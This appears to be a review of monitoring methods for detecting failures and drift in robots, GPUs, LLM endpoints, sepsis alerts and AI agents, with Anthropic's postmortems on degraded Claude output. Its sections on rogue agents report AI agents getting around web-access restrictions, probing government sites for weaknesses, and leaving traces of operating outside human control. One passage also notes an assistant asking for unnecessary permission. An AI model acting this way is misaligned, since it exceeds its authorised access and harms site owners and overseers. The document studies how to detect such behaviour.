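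The main simulated test covered four tasks, such as placing a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms. Each had 1,000 runs under normal conditions and 2,000 in which the camera was knocked out of place partway through. Real robots folded towels and cleaned up spills in tests of 20 or 50 runs. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures average the best result among several scores, so an operator choosing one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy. Some of the real-robot tests had very few failures. In one towel test only 2 of 20 runs failed, so the share caught could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

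Xu and colleagues measure detection time from the start of the run, so it is neither a delay nor a lead time. On average, their fastest scores raised the alarm in less time than a successful run takes. This is an easy standard, but an earlier method called STAC, which measures how much a robot's successive plans disagree, did not meet it. With STAC's fixed threshold, the average alarm on the peg task came at step 352, although successful runs took only 151 steps, so a timer would have been faster. Replacing the fixed threshold with a time-varying one brought the alarm forward to step 119 and improved accuracy. On the can-moving task with the camera knocked, the same change moved the alarm from step 386 to 208, which was still later than the 116 steps successful runs took, and accuracy fell.

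The threshold was less reliable when conditions changed. When the real robots started with a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, thresholds set under normal conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that perhaps they should count as failures, but that would redefine failure after seeing which runs raised alarms. They also suggest recalibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but an operator won't have any when those conditions first appear.

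### Detecting failures on new tasks

A robot that accepts any written instruction will be given tasks for which nobody has calibrated a threshold. *SAFE* therefore trains one detector on successful and failed runs of many tasks and tests it on other tasks. At each step, the detector computes a failure score from the final layer of the robot's model.

The simulated tests used 50 runs of each of ten LIBERO tasks for each of three models, and 100 runs of each of eight tasks in a second simulator. The real robot attempted 13 tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. On new simulated tasks, the better version of the detector had an average AUC of 0.78. On the real robot, its AUC was 0.87 for tasks it had trained on but only 0.64 for new ones. The best competing method had an AUC of 0.60 on those new tasks, a difference well within the variation between repeated tests.

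Of the three robot studies, only this one compares alarms with failure times marked by people. In simulation, many alarms came before the marked times. For one model on LIBERO, the detector flagged 40% of failures after just the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the detector was probably responding to the starting scene or the instruction. Such a warning is useful, but it predicts that a task is likely to fail rather than detecting something that has already gone wrong.

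Those early alarms also came with extra false ones. The comparison used a threshold meant to flag at most 15% of successful runs, but it flagged more than that for this model. The threshold came from the training tasks, and scores on new tasks followed a different distribution.

### The price of an earlier alarm

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combine two scores in a detector called FIPER. The first measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A network is trained on successful runs to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights, and its error is larger when the scene is new. The second score measures how uncertain the policy is. FIPER draws many possible next movements for the same scene and computes their *entropy*, a measure of how widely they scatter. The score is high when the movements go in every direction,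 but low when they form two tight clusters, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the most recent steps and normally raises an alarm only if both sums are too high. It was tested on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Each simulated task had 50 successful runs for training and calibration, and each real task had 10. Balanced accuracy averaged 78%, and alarms for detected failures came, on average, 30% of the way to the time limit.

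The next table shows how much these results depend on the threshold. A *whole-run* threshold is a conformal threshold that limits the share of successful runs that ever cross it. It can be constant or vary over time. A *per-step* threshold limits only the share of successful runs that cross it at any given step.

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average alarm, as share of time limit |
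|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Whole-run, constant | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Both scores | Whole-run, varying | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores | Per-step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score | Whole-run, constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either score | Whole-run, varying | 98% | 82% | 8% |
| Either score | Per-step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

The last row describes a detector that flags almost every run almost immediately, so the useful choice is between the second and third rows. With a time limit of 60 seconds, switching from the varying whole-run threshold to the per-step one moves the average alarm from 28 seconds to 18. If 10 runs in 100 fail, the operator catches about nine failures instead of seven, but false alarms rise from about 14 to 32. That may be worth it for a robot that works beside people, but probably not for one that folds towels.

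The ten seconds are approximate because each average covers only the failures the detector caught. The stricter threshold misses 28% of failures and the looser one 9%, so the two averages cover different sets of runs.

With per-step thresholds, false alarms accumulate over the steps of a run. But even the whole-run thresholds flagged 13% to 16% of successful runs, although Römer and colleagues had set the limit between 1% and 10%. This is probably because the tests included successful runs with altered objects or starting positions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the unfamiliarity score and calibrate its threshold, but the guarantee strictly requires separate runs.

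Römer and colleagues also compared ways of accumulating evidence. Summing scores from the start of the run made alarms come much later, and it worked best on tasks where failed runs last much longer than successful ones. Unlike the total in CUSUM, which normal observations lower, this sum can only grow, so any run that lasts long enough will cross a fixed threshold. Judging each step alone was slightly faster but flagged most successful runs. Summing over a window of recent steps avoided both the long delay and the many false alarms.

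### Graphics processors that disappear

*When GPUs Fail Quietly* (Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel, 2026) uses records from a computing centre in Göttingen, which are much less detailed than the streams of images robots supply. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that run most AI models. A monitoring system recorded their temperature, power use and load, along with signals about the monitoring itself, such as how many values each collection returned.

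The study concentrates on GPUs that "fall off the bus", meaning the computer suddenly loses contact with them. In most cases, temperature, power and load gave little or no warning. The most noticeable changes were that the GPU's readings disappeared and each collection contained fewer values. However, readings were ten minutes apart, so a brief change just before the failure could have gone unrecorded.

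The disappearance of readings can't count as advance warning of a failure, because Bidollahkhani and colleagues dated each failure by the drop in the number of values. They did so because the operators' catalogue gave only the day of each incident. Even with a lead time of zero, an alarm on missing readings would have cut the detection delay by hours on 12 June 2025, when the readings vanished many hours before the centre's routine health check detected the problem.

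This evidence comes from five incidents on two machines. The catalogue held seven incidents of this type, but two lacked usable records.

The study's published lead times are for a different target, the "weak event", which Bidollahkhani and colleagues used because they lacked precise failure labels. A weak event is at least three consecutive windows in which a measure of temperature drift was in its top 1%. Each window covers an hour of readings, and a new one starts every ten minutes. Lead time is the number of windows between the first alert and the start of the weak event, counting only alerts in the previous 48 windows, or eight hours. Every method could flag 1% of windows.

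The table converts the results to minutes. The z-score method measures how far readings are from their usual values. Isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate one window from the others, and one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of the data.

| Method | GPU readings only: median lead | Longest | With monitoring signals: median lead | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
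| z-score | 0 | 80 | 10 | 50 | 17 |
| Isolation forest | 0 | 100 | 15 | 290 | 70 |
| One-class SVM | 0 | 110 | 0 | 260 | 48 |

Adding signals about the monitoring system appears to help isolation forest most. But an eight-hour lookback counts some alerts that precede a failure only by chance. Isolation forest with monitoring signals raised its alerts in 17 bursts among 8,000 windows. If those bursts had fallen at random, the average lead time would have been roughly 30 minutes, counting events without an early alert as zero. The z-score method on GPU readings alone also had 17 bursts, and its average lead was 17 minutes, so it did no better than chance.

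Isolation forest's average lead of 70 minutes is above the chance level, but the published averages suggest there were only six weak events. If so, one lead of 290 minutes accounts for most of the result, and the other five average 26 minutes. These figures don't show how early the method would warn of a GPU failure, because a weak event is only a spell of unusual temperatures.

### Whether something happened, and how much

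In the GPU records, the most informative fact was whether a reading existed. Beadles and Cain (2026), in *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data*, found something similar in records of office workers. They studied how to detect insider threats, which are people with legitimate access who harm the organisation, for example by copying its files. Most hours in an employee's log are empty, so a detector trained to reproduce the whole log learns mainly to reproduce zeros.

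Beadles and Cain split each record into a presence channel and an amount channel. Suppose an employee copies no files at 01:00, one at 02:00 and 40 at 10:00. The presence channel is then 0, 1, 1 and the amount channel is 0, 1, 40. If this employee had never worked at night before, the 1 at 02:00 is unusual in the presence channel, but in the amount channel it is small next to the 40.

One study trained a network to compress and reconstruct normal periods, so that large reconstruction errors point to unusual ones. The method ignores errors in the amount of activity wherever there was none. The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the errors in the two channels, and the weights show which channel was more useful. The data were synthetic logs that included 99 malicious users.

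For short attacks, which typically lasted 1.4 or 6 days depending on the type, nearly all the useful signal came from presence. The best PR-AUC was 0.77, reached by giving the amounts no weight. Adding the two errors without weighting them gave 0.40, so the amounts were obscuring the signal. For attacks that typically lasted 55 or 75 days, the best PR-AUC was 0.91, and both channels contributed. A long attack changes how much someone does over many days, so the amounts provide more evidence.

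Beadles and Cain then added normal records from other employees as noise. In 24-hour windows, PR-AUC fell from 0.75 to 0.57 for short attacks but hardly changed for long ones. They conclude that noise makes amounts less reliable and shifts the weight towards presence. Their results mostly fit this pattern, but all the weight went to amounts for long attacks in 12-hour windows, with or without noise.

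The weights are weaker evidence than they look, because Beadles and Cain chose them to maximise PR-AUC on the test data. The study also can't measure lead time. It scores periods that overlap an attack and by default leaves out the week after the attack and the week before it, when an early alarm would have to come.

### When silence is a signal

Missing records are informative only where records normally arrive. The invoice company logs about 28 calls a minute on average. If calls came independently and at a steady rate, a minute without one would practically never occur by chance, which would make it an excellent rare-firing signal. Under the same assumptions, an agent that runs three times a day on average would have a day with no runs about once in 20 days. Real traffic also falls at night and on holidays, so the operator needs a separate expected rate for those times.

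Unexpected activity can also be a rare-firing signal, such as a payment at 03:00 by an agent that had never made a payment at night before. An operator who logs only daily totals will lose this signal. Recording whether each tool was used in each hour would preserve it and add little data to the log.

A broken logger can be mistaken for a broken system. In the GPU study, for example, the monitoring software could fail while the chips kept working. Bidollahkhani and colleagues list statistics on gaps among the results they have yet to export, so their study doesn't establish how often readings vanish from a healthy machine, and the false alarm rate for missing readings is unknown.

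If a dashboard shows missing error counts as zero, an hour when the logger was down looks like an hour without errors. Beadles and Cain fill empty periods with zeros, so an employee whose records were lost would look the same as one who stayed at home. A log should therefore store "no activity" and "no data" as different values.

The pattern of a gap can help identify its cause. If one GPU's readings stop while others in the same machine continue, the monitoring system is probably working. If all readings from the machine stop, the fault could be in the machine, the network or the monitoring. A check that bypasses the logger can narrow this down. The Göttingen centre's health check, for example, asks each machine every 30 minutes to list its GPUs. The invoice company could send a test invoice every few minutes and look for both the reply and the log entry. A reply without a log entry would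 suggest a fault in the logger, while a missing reply would suggest a fault in the endpoint or the connection.

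## Observation: monitoring systems in use

In experiments and replays, researchers know which runs or endpoints are faulty, but people monitoring a system in use do not. An alarm may be false, and a month without alarms may include changes that the detector missed, so they can seldom calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate. But observation is the only way to learn how often real systems change, how real traffic affects a detector, and whether anyone can confirm an alarm.

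### Changes on live endpoints

After testing logprob tracking in the laboratory, Chauvin and colleagues used it on 189 live endpoints from 10 providers. They sampled the endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025, though they tracked many for only part of that time. Observation averaged about 12 weeks per endpoint and totalled 42.8 years across all endpoints.

The alarm rule, which responds only to large changes, flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 were on free endpoints whose paid versions also changed, so there were at most 35 separate events. The intervals in the table were calculated from the published counts, on the assumption that changes happen independently.

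| Provider | Endpoints | Years of observation | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 | 0.4 to 1.5 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 | 0.7 to 4.1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 to 2.0 |
| Four others | 23 | 5.6 | 4 | 0.2 to 1.8 |

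The absence of alarms on OpenAI's endpoints is fairly good evidence that large changes to them were rare. Hyperbolic's 1.8 years without an alarm are not good evidence of this, because they are compatible with two changes per endpoint per year. The true uncertainty is probably greater than these intervals suggest, since one software update can change many endpoints at once.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Chauvin and colleagues find this notable because users might expect a model with public weights to be more stable. However, most of the endpoints served open-weight models. If all the endpoints from OpenAI, xAI and Azure served closed models, open-weight models made up about 74% of the observation time, and would have had about 27 of the 37 changes if both kinds changed at the same rate. The excess of seven may be because each company that hosts an open-weight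 model chooses its own software, hardware and degree of quantization, even though the published weights stay the same.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers in June and July 2025 about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That makes a change at Nebius plausible but doesn't confirm any particular alarm. Confirming a change also wouldn't show that it mattered. In one case at Chutes, for example, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the endpoint converts text to tokens.

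An outside monitor can also lose its signal without warning. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there. An earlier project called DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

B3IT works only on endpoints with border inputs, which are prompts on which two answers tie. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 live endpoints from 34 providers, trying up to 2,000 prompts on each, and found at least one border input on 76% of them. The share rose to 78% when they included models that write out their reasoning before answering, but this reasoning makes every check more expensive.

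The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier list, each checked once a day for 23 days. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the distance from the reference sample stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least another four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule filters out brief flukes, but it delays the alarm until at least four days after the change and can't detect changes in the first or last few days of the study.

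The public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company, confirmed one of the eight alarms. It shows that on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model with 14 billion weights. Two more alarms concerned DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had redirected that model to a newer version on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two companies may have done the same. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a competitor's changelog. The other five alarms remain unexplained.

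Eight changes in 23 days amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. B3IT may have detected smaller changes, but the two studies also covered different endpoints and periods. With so few changes, the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 4.7, so the true rates could be close.

### Counting sepsis alerts

A count of a medical AI system's outputs showed that its behaviour changed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Epic Sepsis Model scores hospital patients for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts before and after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, including at most one alert per patient per day.

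| Week beginning, in days after the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9.4% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Nurses at the University of Michigan said there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

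The share of patients with an alert would have revealed the change sooner than the number of alerts. Over the nine weeks up to and including the week of the first case, the hospitals had between 863 and 983 alerts a day, for 8.5% to 9.6% of patients. In the next week, they had 911 alerts a day, which was within the earlier range, but the share of patients had risen above its range. The number of alerts left its range a week later. A hospital that followed this average pattern and tracked the share could have noticed the change one to two weeks before Michigan paused its alerts. But a single hospital's figures fluctuate more than the total for 24, and nine normal weeks can't support a p-value below 0.1.

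Neither figure shows the cause. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many low-risk patients were missing. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share from 9.4% to 14.4% at most. The rest of that increase, and the whole increase in the number of alerts, must have come from patients the model scored as sicker. Those scores may have been correct, or the model may have misclassified COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues, citing Finlayson and colleagues (2021), call the second possibility dataset shift, meaning that a model performs worse because the mix of cases has changed. They did not measure accuracy, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They note that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

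Hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis, so researchers can measure a model's accuracy. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, the Epic model caught 33% of sepsis cases in an independent test, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. False alarms remain common in newer work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates a model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The model caught 62% of the sepsis cases and raised about six false alerts for every true one.

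In the 2026 evaluation, 13.6% of the model's predictions in the first two hours of a stay were high enough for an alert, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. A day with many new admissions will therefore produce more alerts even if nothing is wrong, so anyone monitoring alert counts should compare patients at the same stage of their stay. Wong and colleagues conclude that health systems must be able to assess AI alerts quickly and switch them off if necessary. Michigan's pause relieved its nurses, but it also left staff without any correct warnings the model was giving.

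### A cheap pass over every session

Operators with full logs have too much to read rather than too little. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* covered in April 2026, is meant for them. The product was still in private preview in September. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it works in three layers:

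1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan all sessions for outliers.
2. A language model reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation.
3. Where a case needs closer study, the system examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* gives the example of an agent that lists a shop's inventory. A user asks for 100 items at a time until the agent has read out the entire catalogue. No call fails, and the session breaks no explicit rule. The system's first layer flags the session for its many repeated calls, and the second identifies it as an attempt to copy the catalogue. The system gives this finding a "probability" of 95%, which is its score for this one session, not the share of its findings that are correct.

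Google Cloud's overview contains no catch rate or false alarm rate, but made-up figures can show how the first layer limits the number of anomalies the system catches. Suppose one session in 10,000 is anomalous. The first layer flags 70% of anomalous sessions and 2% of normal ones, and the language model then confirms 90% of the anomalous sessions it checks and 5% of the normal ones. In a million sessions, the language model receives about 20,000, finds 63 of the 100 anomalies and raises about 1,000 false alarms. A perfect language model would eliminate the false alarms but still find only 70 anomalies, because the first layer doesn't flag the other 30.

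The hardest faults to catch would be those that leave the number and sequence of calls unchanged, such as approving a payment against the wrong supplier's order.

The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it can't stop the step it is analysing. An application can use a finding to block later tool calls. That might save half of the shop's catalogue, but it would be too late to stop a wrong payment made in a single step.

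The product also requires extensive logs. An agent must run on Google's platform, use Google's development kit for Python, keep its logs in the United States and record prompts and responses, which OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out by default. Agents that don't meet these requirements do not appear in the product's list of agents, so a security team that treated the list as a complete inventory would miss the agents with the sparsest logs.

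A Google engineer told Help Net Security that the company is working on a way for users to write their own detectors and check their accuracy on past traffic. If that traffic contained no known anomalies, users could find a detector's false alarms but not its misses.

### What outsiders can see

People without access to the logs can look for traces that a misbehaving system leaves in public, an approach known as *open-source intelligence*. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts. They rated 12 kinds of trace that might reveal an AI system operating outside human control, based on how feasible each is to collect and how valuable it would be for detection. Seven of the 12 follow.

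| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Users' transcripts of manipulative or disobedient behaviour | High | High |
| Output that goes far beyond the task, or skill out of proportion to the goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Unexpected connections, or copies on other machines | Low, or high with a regulator's access | High |
| Reports in AI incident databases | High | Medium |
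| Recurring habits, such as preferred web domains | Medium | Medium |
| Continuous activity at an inhuman pace | Medium | Low |

Transcripts rate highly partly because they are already being used to monitor AI systems. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations that users shared publicly, which outsiders can read without the provider's permission. But users post only the conversations that strike them as odd, so nobody can tell from these what share of all conversations went wrong. A rising number of posts may just mean that more people are using the product. Users can also leave out the instruction that caused the odd reply.

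Bollinger and colleagues value network traffic because an advanced agent has to call a large model for each step of its reasoning, and few companies run such models. However, only those companies and their cloud providers can see the traffic, so outsiders would need their cooperation. An organisation can more easily monitor its own network. On 28 July 2026, the security team at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, not counting the time before discovery.

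The ratings are expert judgements. Bollinger and colleagues could not test them on real cases because nobody had confirmed a loss of control by June 2026, when they published.

### Agents in public web records

Three months later, Transluce, an independent research lab, reported agent activity that had appeared in public records since at least March. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, studied a free service that opens web addresses for users and checks them for threats. They found about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents using the service to get around restrictions on their web access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes three cases in which agents failed to retrieve data in the ordinary way and then probed the site for weaknesses.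 Transluce linked two of these cases to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed as its own.

A week later, a second report, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), described further activity in Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that retrieves pages on request. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude and unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers found no case in their data of agents obtaining non-public information.

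Even spread over a full day, 200,000 requests come to more than two per second. That pace suggests a program, but an ordinary program could have sustained it. The content of the requests was more revealing, because they specified the year, measure and states needed to answer a bullying question from DeepSearchQA, a public Google benchmark for web research. More than 10,000 of them also contained a label beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of these used the combination of settings that fits the question. These details were available because the archive had kept the full web addresses. A log of only times and request counts would have shown the burst but not its purpose.

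Attributing the activity to a developer is harder, since anyone can type "oai" into a web address. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways, but it was still investigating the Department of Education case, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*. Cable and colleagues also found 899 requests to Canada's national library and archives, including 13 attempted attacks, but do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI. Similar tactics do not prove a common origin. In October 2026, volunteers writing for Transluce's *Incident Investigations* linked models from three other developers to attempts to get around website restrictions, and described another pattern of searches whose model and operator are unknown.

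The public records are also incomplete. On 14 June, agents tried to register an account with urlquery.net, which lets account holders keep their scans private. Help Net Security reports that the researchers therefore could not rule out successful attacks that left no public trace.

Searching for known habits finds more activity by the same agents, but it can miss agents that behave differently. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave his own AI agent the data from an earlier report and told it to look for the odd names and repeated phrases used by the agents in that report. Within hours he was sharing websites that the report had not mentioned, and a volunteer group he belongs to has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. This number depends on how hard people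 search, so it can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is.

The traces that exposed the agents are closest to recurring habits and inhuman pace in Bollinger and colleagues' ranking. The ranking gives recurring habits medium ratings and inhuman pace a low rating for value. One set of incidents is too little evidence to overturn the ranking, but it suggests that outside monitors should pay more attention to web services that publish records of their users' requests.

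### Coverage, delay and confirmation

| Source | Coverage | Delay | How to confirm an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | Endpoints that return logprobs, but no user traffic | Hours to a day for a large change | Ask the provider, which may refuse |
| B3IT | Endpoints with border inputs, but no user traffic | At least four days under the field study's rule | Check changelogs, which supported one alarm of eight |
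| Sepsis alert counts | All patients the model scores | One to two weeks after the first COVID-19 case with weekly counts | Review patients' diagnoses |
| Google's product | Enrolled agents with logged prompts and responses | Short, but after the step in question | Read the session |
| Users' transcripts | Behaviour that users notice and post | Depends on when users post | Compare with the provider's logs |
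| Public web records | Requests through services that publish them | About three months for the Department of Education | Check the website's logs and ask the developer |

The web records were found late because nobody was looking for them. The evidence from 17 June was public long before researchers reported it, so regularly searching such archives for government addresses could have cut the delay to days. The search would also return many harmless requests, which someone would have to sort through.

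Outsiders can raise an alarm without the operator's cooperation, but they usually need it to confirm one. The invoice company could ask its provider whether the model changed on a certain date, and might get the answer that Lambda gave. The company's position would be stronger if its contract required the provider to disclose such changes.

On 25 September, 100 days after the attempted hack, Cable and colleagues told the Department of Education about it. The department was able to check and found no impact on its website or databases. An organisation that deletes its access logs after thirty days would no longer have had the logs from the time of the attempt.

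## Case reports: degraded answers from chatbots and coding assistants

Outsiders who detect a change in a model seldom learn what caused it, but the company that runs the model sometimes publishes the causes and dates of a failure. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed reports on periods when its products gave worse answers, and OpenAI has published one about ChatGPT.

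Failed requests are much easier to notice than bad answers. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6510* (2026) reports that requests to several Claude models began to fail at 16:11 UTC on 18 August 2026, and that Anthropic posted a public notice nine minutes later. In the incidents the companies wrote up at length, most requests still returned an answer, and five of the seven faults lasted more than a week.

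### Claude in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes several weeks of complaints to three faults. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts and got worse answers as a result. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent more short requests to these servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September and finished deploying it on its own platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September.

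The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some users who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on 25 or 26 August (it gives both dates). The code exposed a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, and this bug sometimes dropped the model's most likely next token. A patch from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but Anthropic removed the patch because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

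Anthropic normally tested changes with benchmarks, spot checks and an initial release to a small group. These tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. If 16% of requests are affected, the expected drop is still only 3.2 points.

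Users reported problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, about three weeks after the first fault began. Its privacy controls slowed the work because they limit when engineers may read conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. Engineers therefore lacked examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

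The reports staff did have were contradictory, because each fault affected different models and platforms at different rates. Follow-up requests also tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during the routing fault had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, which they regarded as standard.

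The stray characters should have been much easier to detect than the misrouted requests, which usually produced ordinary-looking answers of lower quality. Thai characters rarely appear in replies to English questions, and a program can count them without anyone reading the conversation, which avoids the privacy problem. However, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters only after the incident. The fault lasted eight days on Sonnet 4. It seems to have lasted 56.5 hours on Opus 4.1, judging by a status notice with matching dates that the software developer Simon Willison quoted at the time in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*.

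The routing fault probably also had a signal with little background, but outside the answers. A log of each prompt's length and the type of server that handled it would have shown short requests on servers meant for long ones. Anthropic doesn't mention whether it kept such a log. The check is obvious in hindsight, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

Anthropic also had trouble establishing when the faults were over. On 9 September, its series of public notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults as resolved. Three days later, Anthropic added that the second fault also affected an older model, Opus 3. It never managed to reproduce that fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

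Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous evaluations on the systems that serve users, and better tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Within seven months, Anthropic faced another wave of complaints, this time about Claude Code. The program wraps a Claude model in software that supplies instructions, tools and the history of the session. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in that software:

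1. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Long pauses had made the program look frozen. It reversed the change on 7 April.
2. On 26 March, it began to delete old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working but increasingly forgot why it had done things. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
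3. On 16 April, it told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final reply. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic's tests showed the first problem before release. Intelligence was slightly lower at medium effort, and the company accepted this in exchange for speed. A better detector wouldn't have helped, because the company had already seen the effect but misjudged how much users would mind.

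The deletion bug got past code reviews, automated tests and staff who used the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. But the bug left a trace in the metadata. Anthropic caches recent prompts to avoid processing them again, and the repeated deletions made later requests miss the cache. The company believes these misses are why some users also complained of reaching their usage limits too soon. Counting cache misses in resumed sessions might have revealed the bug without anyone having to judge code quality.

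The length limit passed several weeks of evaluations. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations while removing instructions one line at a time, and one showed a 3% drop.

One customer found a much clearer signal in its own logs. Stella Laurenzo, who directs an AI group at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions. A script flagged each time Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*, these flags rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. The change is striking, but a signal chosen after looking at bad sessions will tend to look better than it would on new ones.

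Few users could have repeated this analysis. In Hacker News' *Issue*, an online discussion of Laurenzo's findings, a commenter warned that Claude Code deletes its local logs after 20 days by default. By 6 April, the date of the discussion, anyone who had kept that setting had lost the logs from before March that they needed as a baseline.

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, joined the discussion and defended the recent changes. He said the program no longer showed the model's reasoning or stored it in local transcripts, which could make the model appear to think less than it did. Anthropic restored the higher effort setting the next day and fixed the deletion bug three days after that.

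Other users in the discussion had noticed no decline, and one cited an outside tracker that showed no problem. Such trackers can easily miss a small drop. The maker of one that ran 50 programming tasks a day acknowledged on Hacker News that its daily results were too uncertain to be very useful. If about half the tasks succeed, the 95% interval is ±14 percentage points for a day's result and ±5 points for a week's, so a 3% drop would be hard to see in either.

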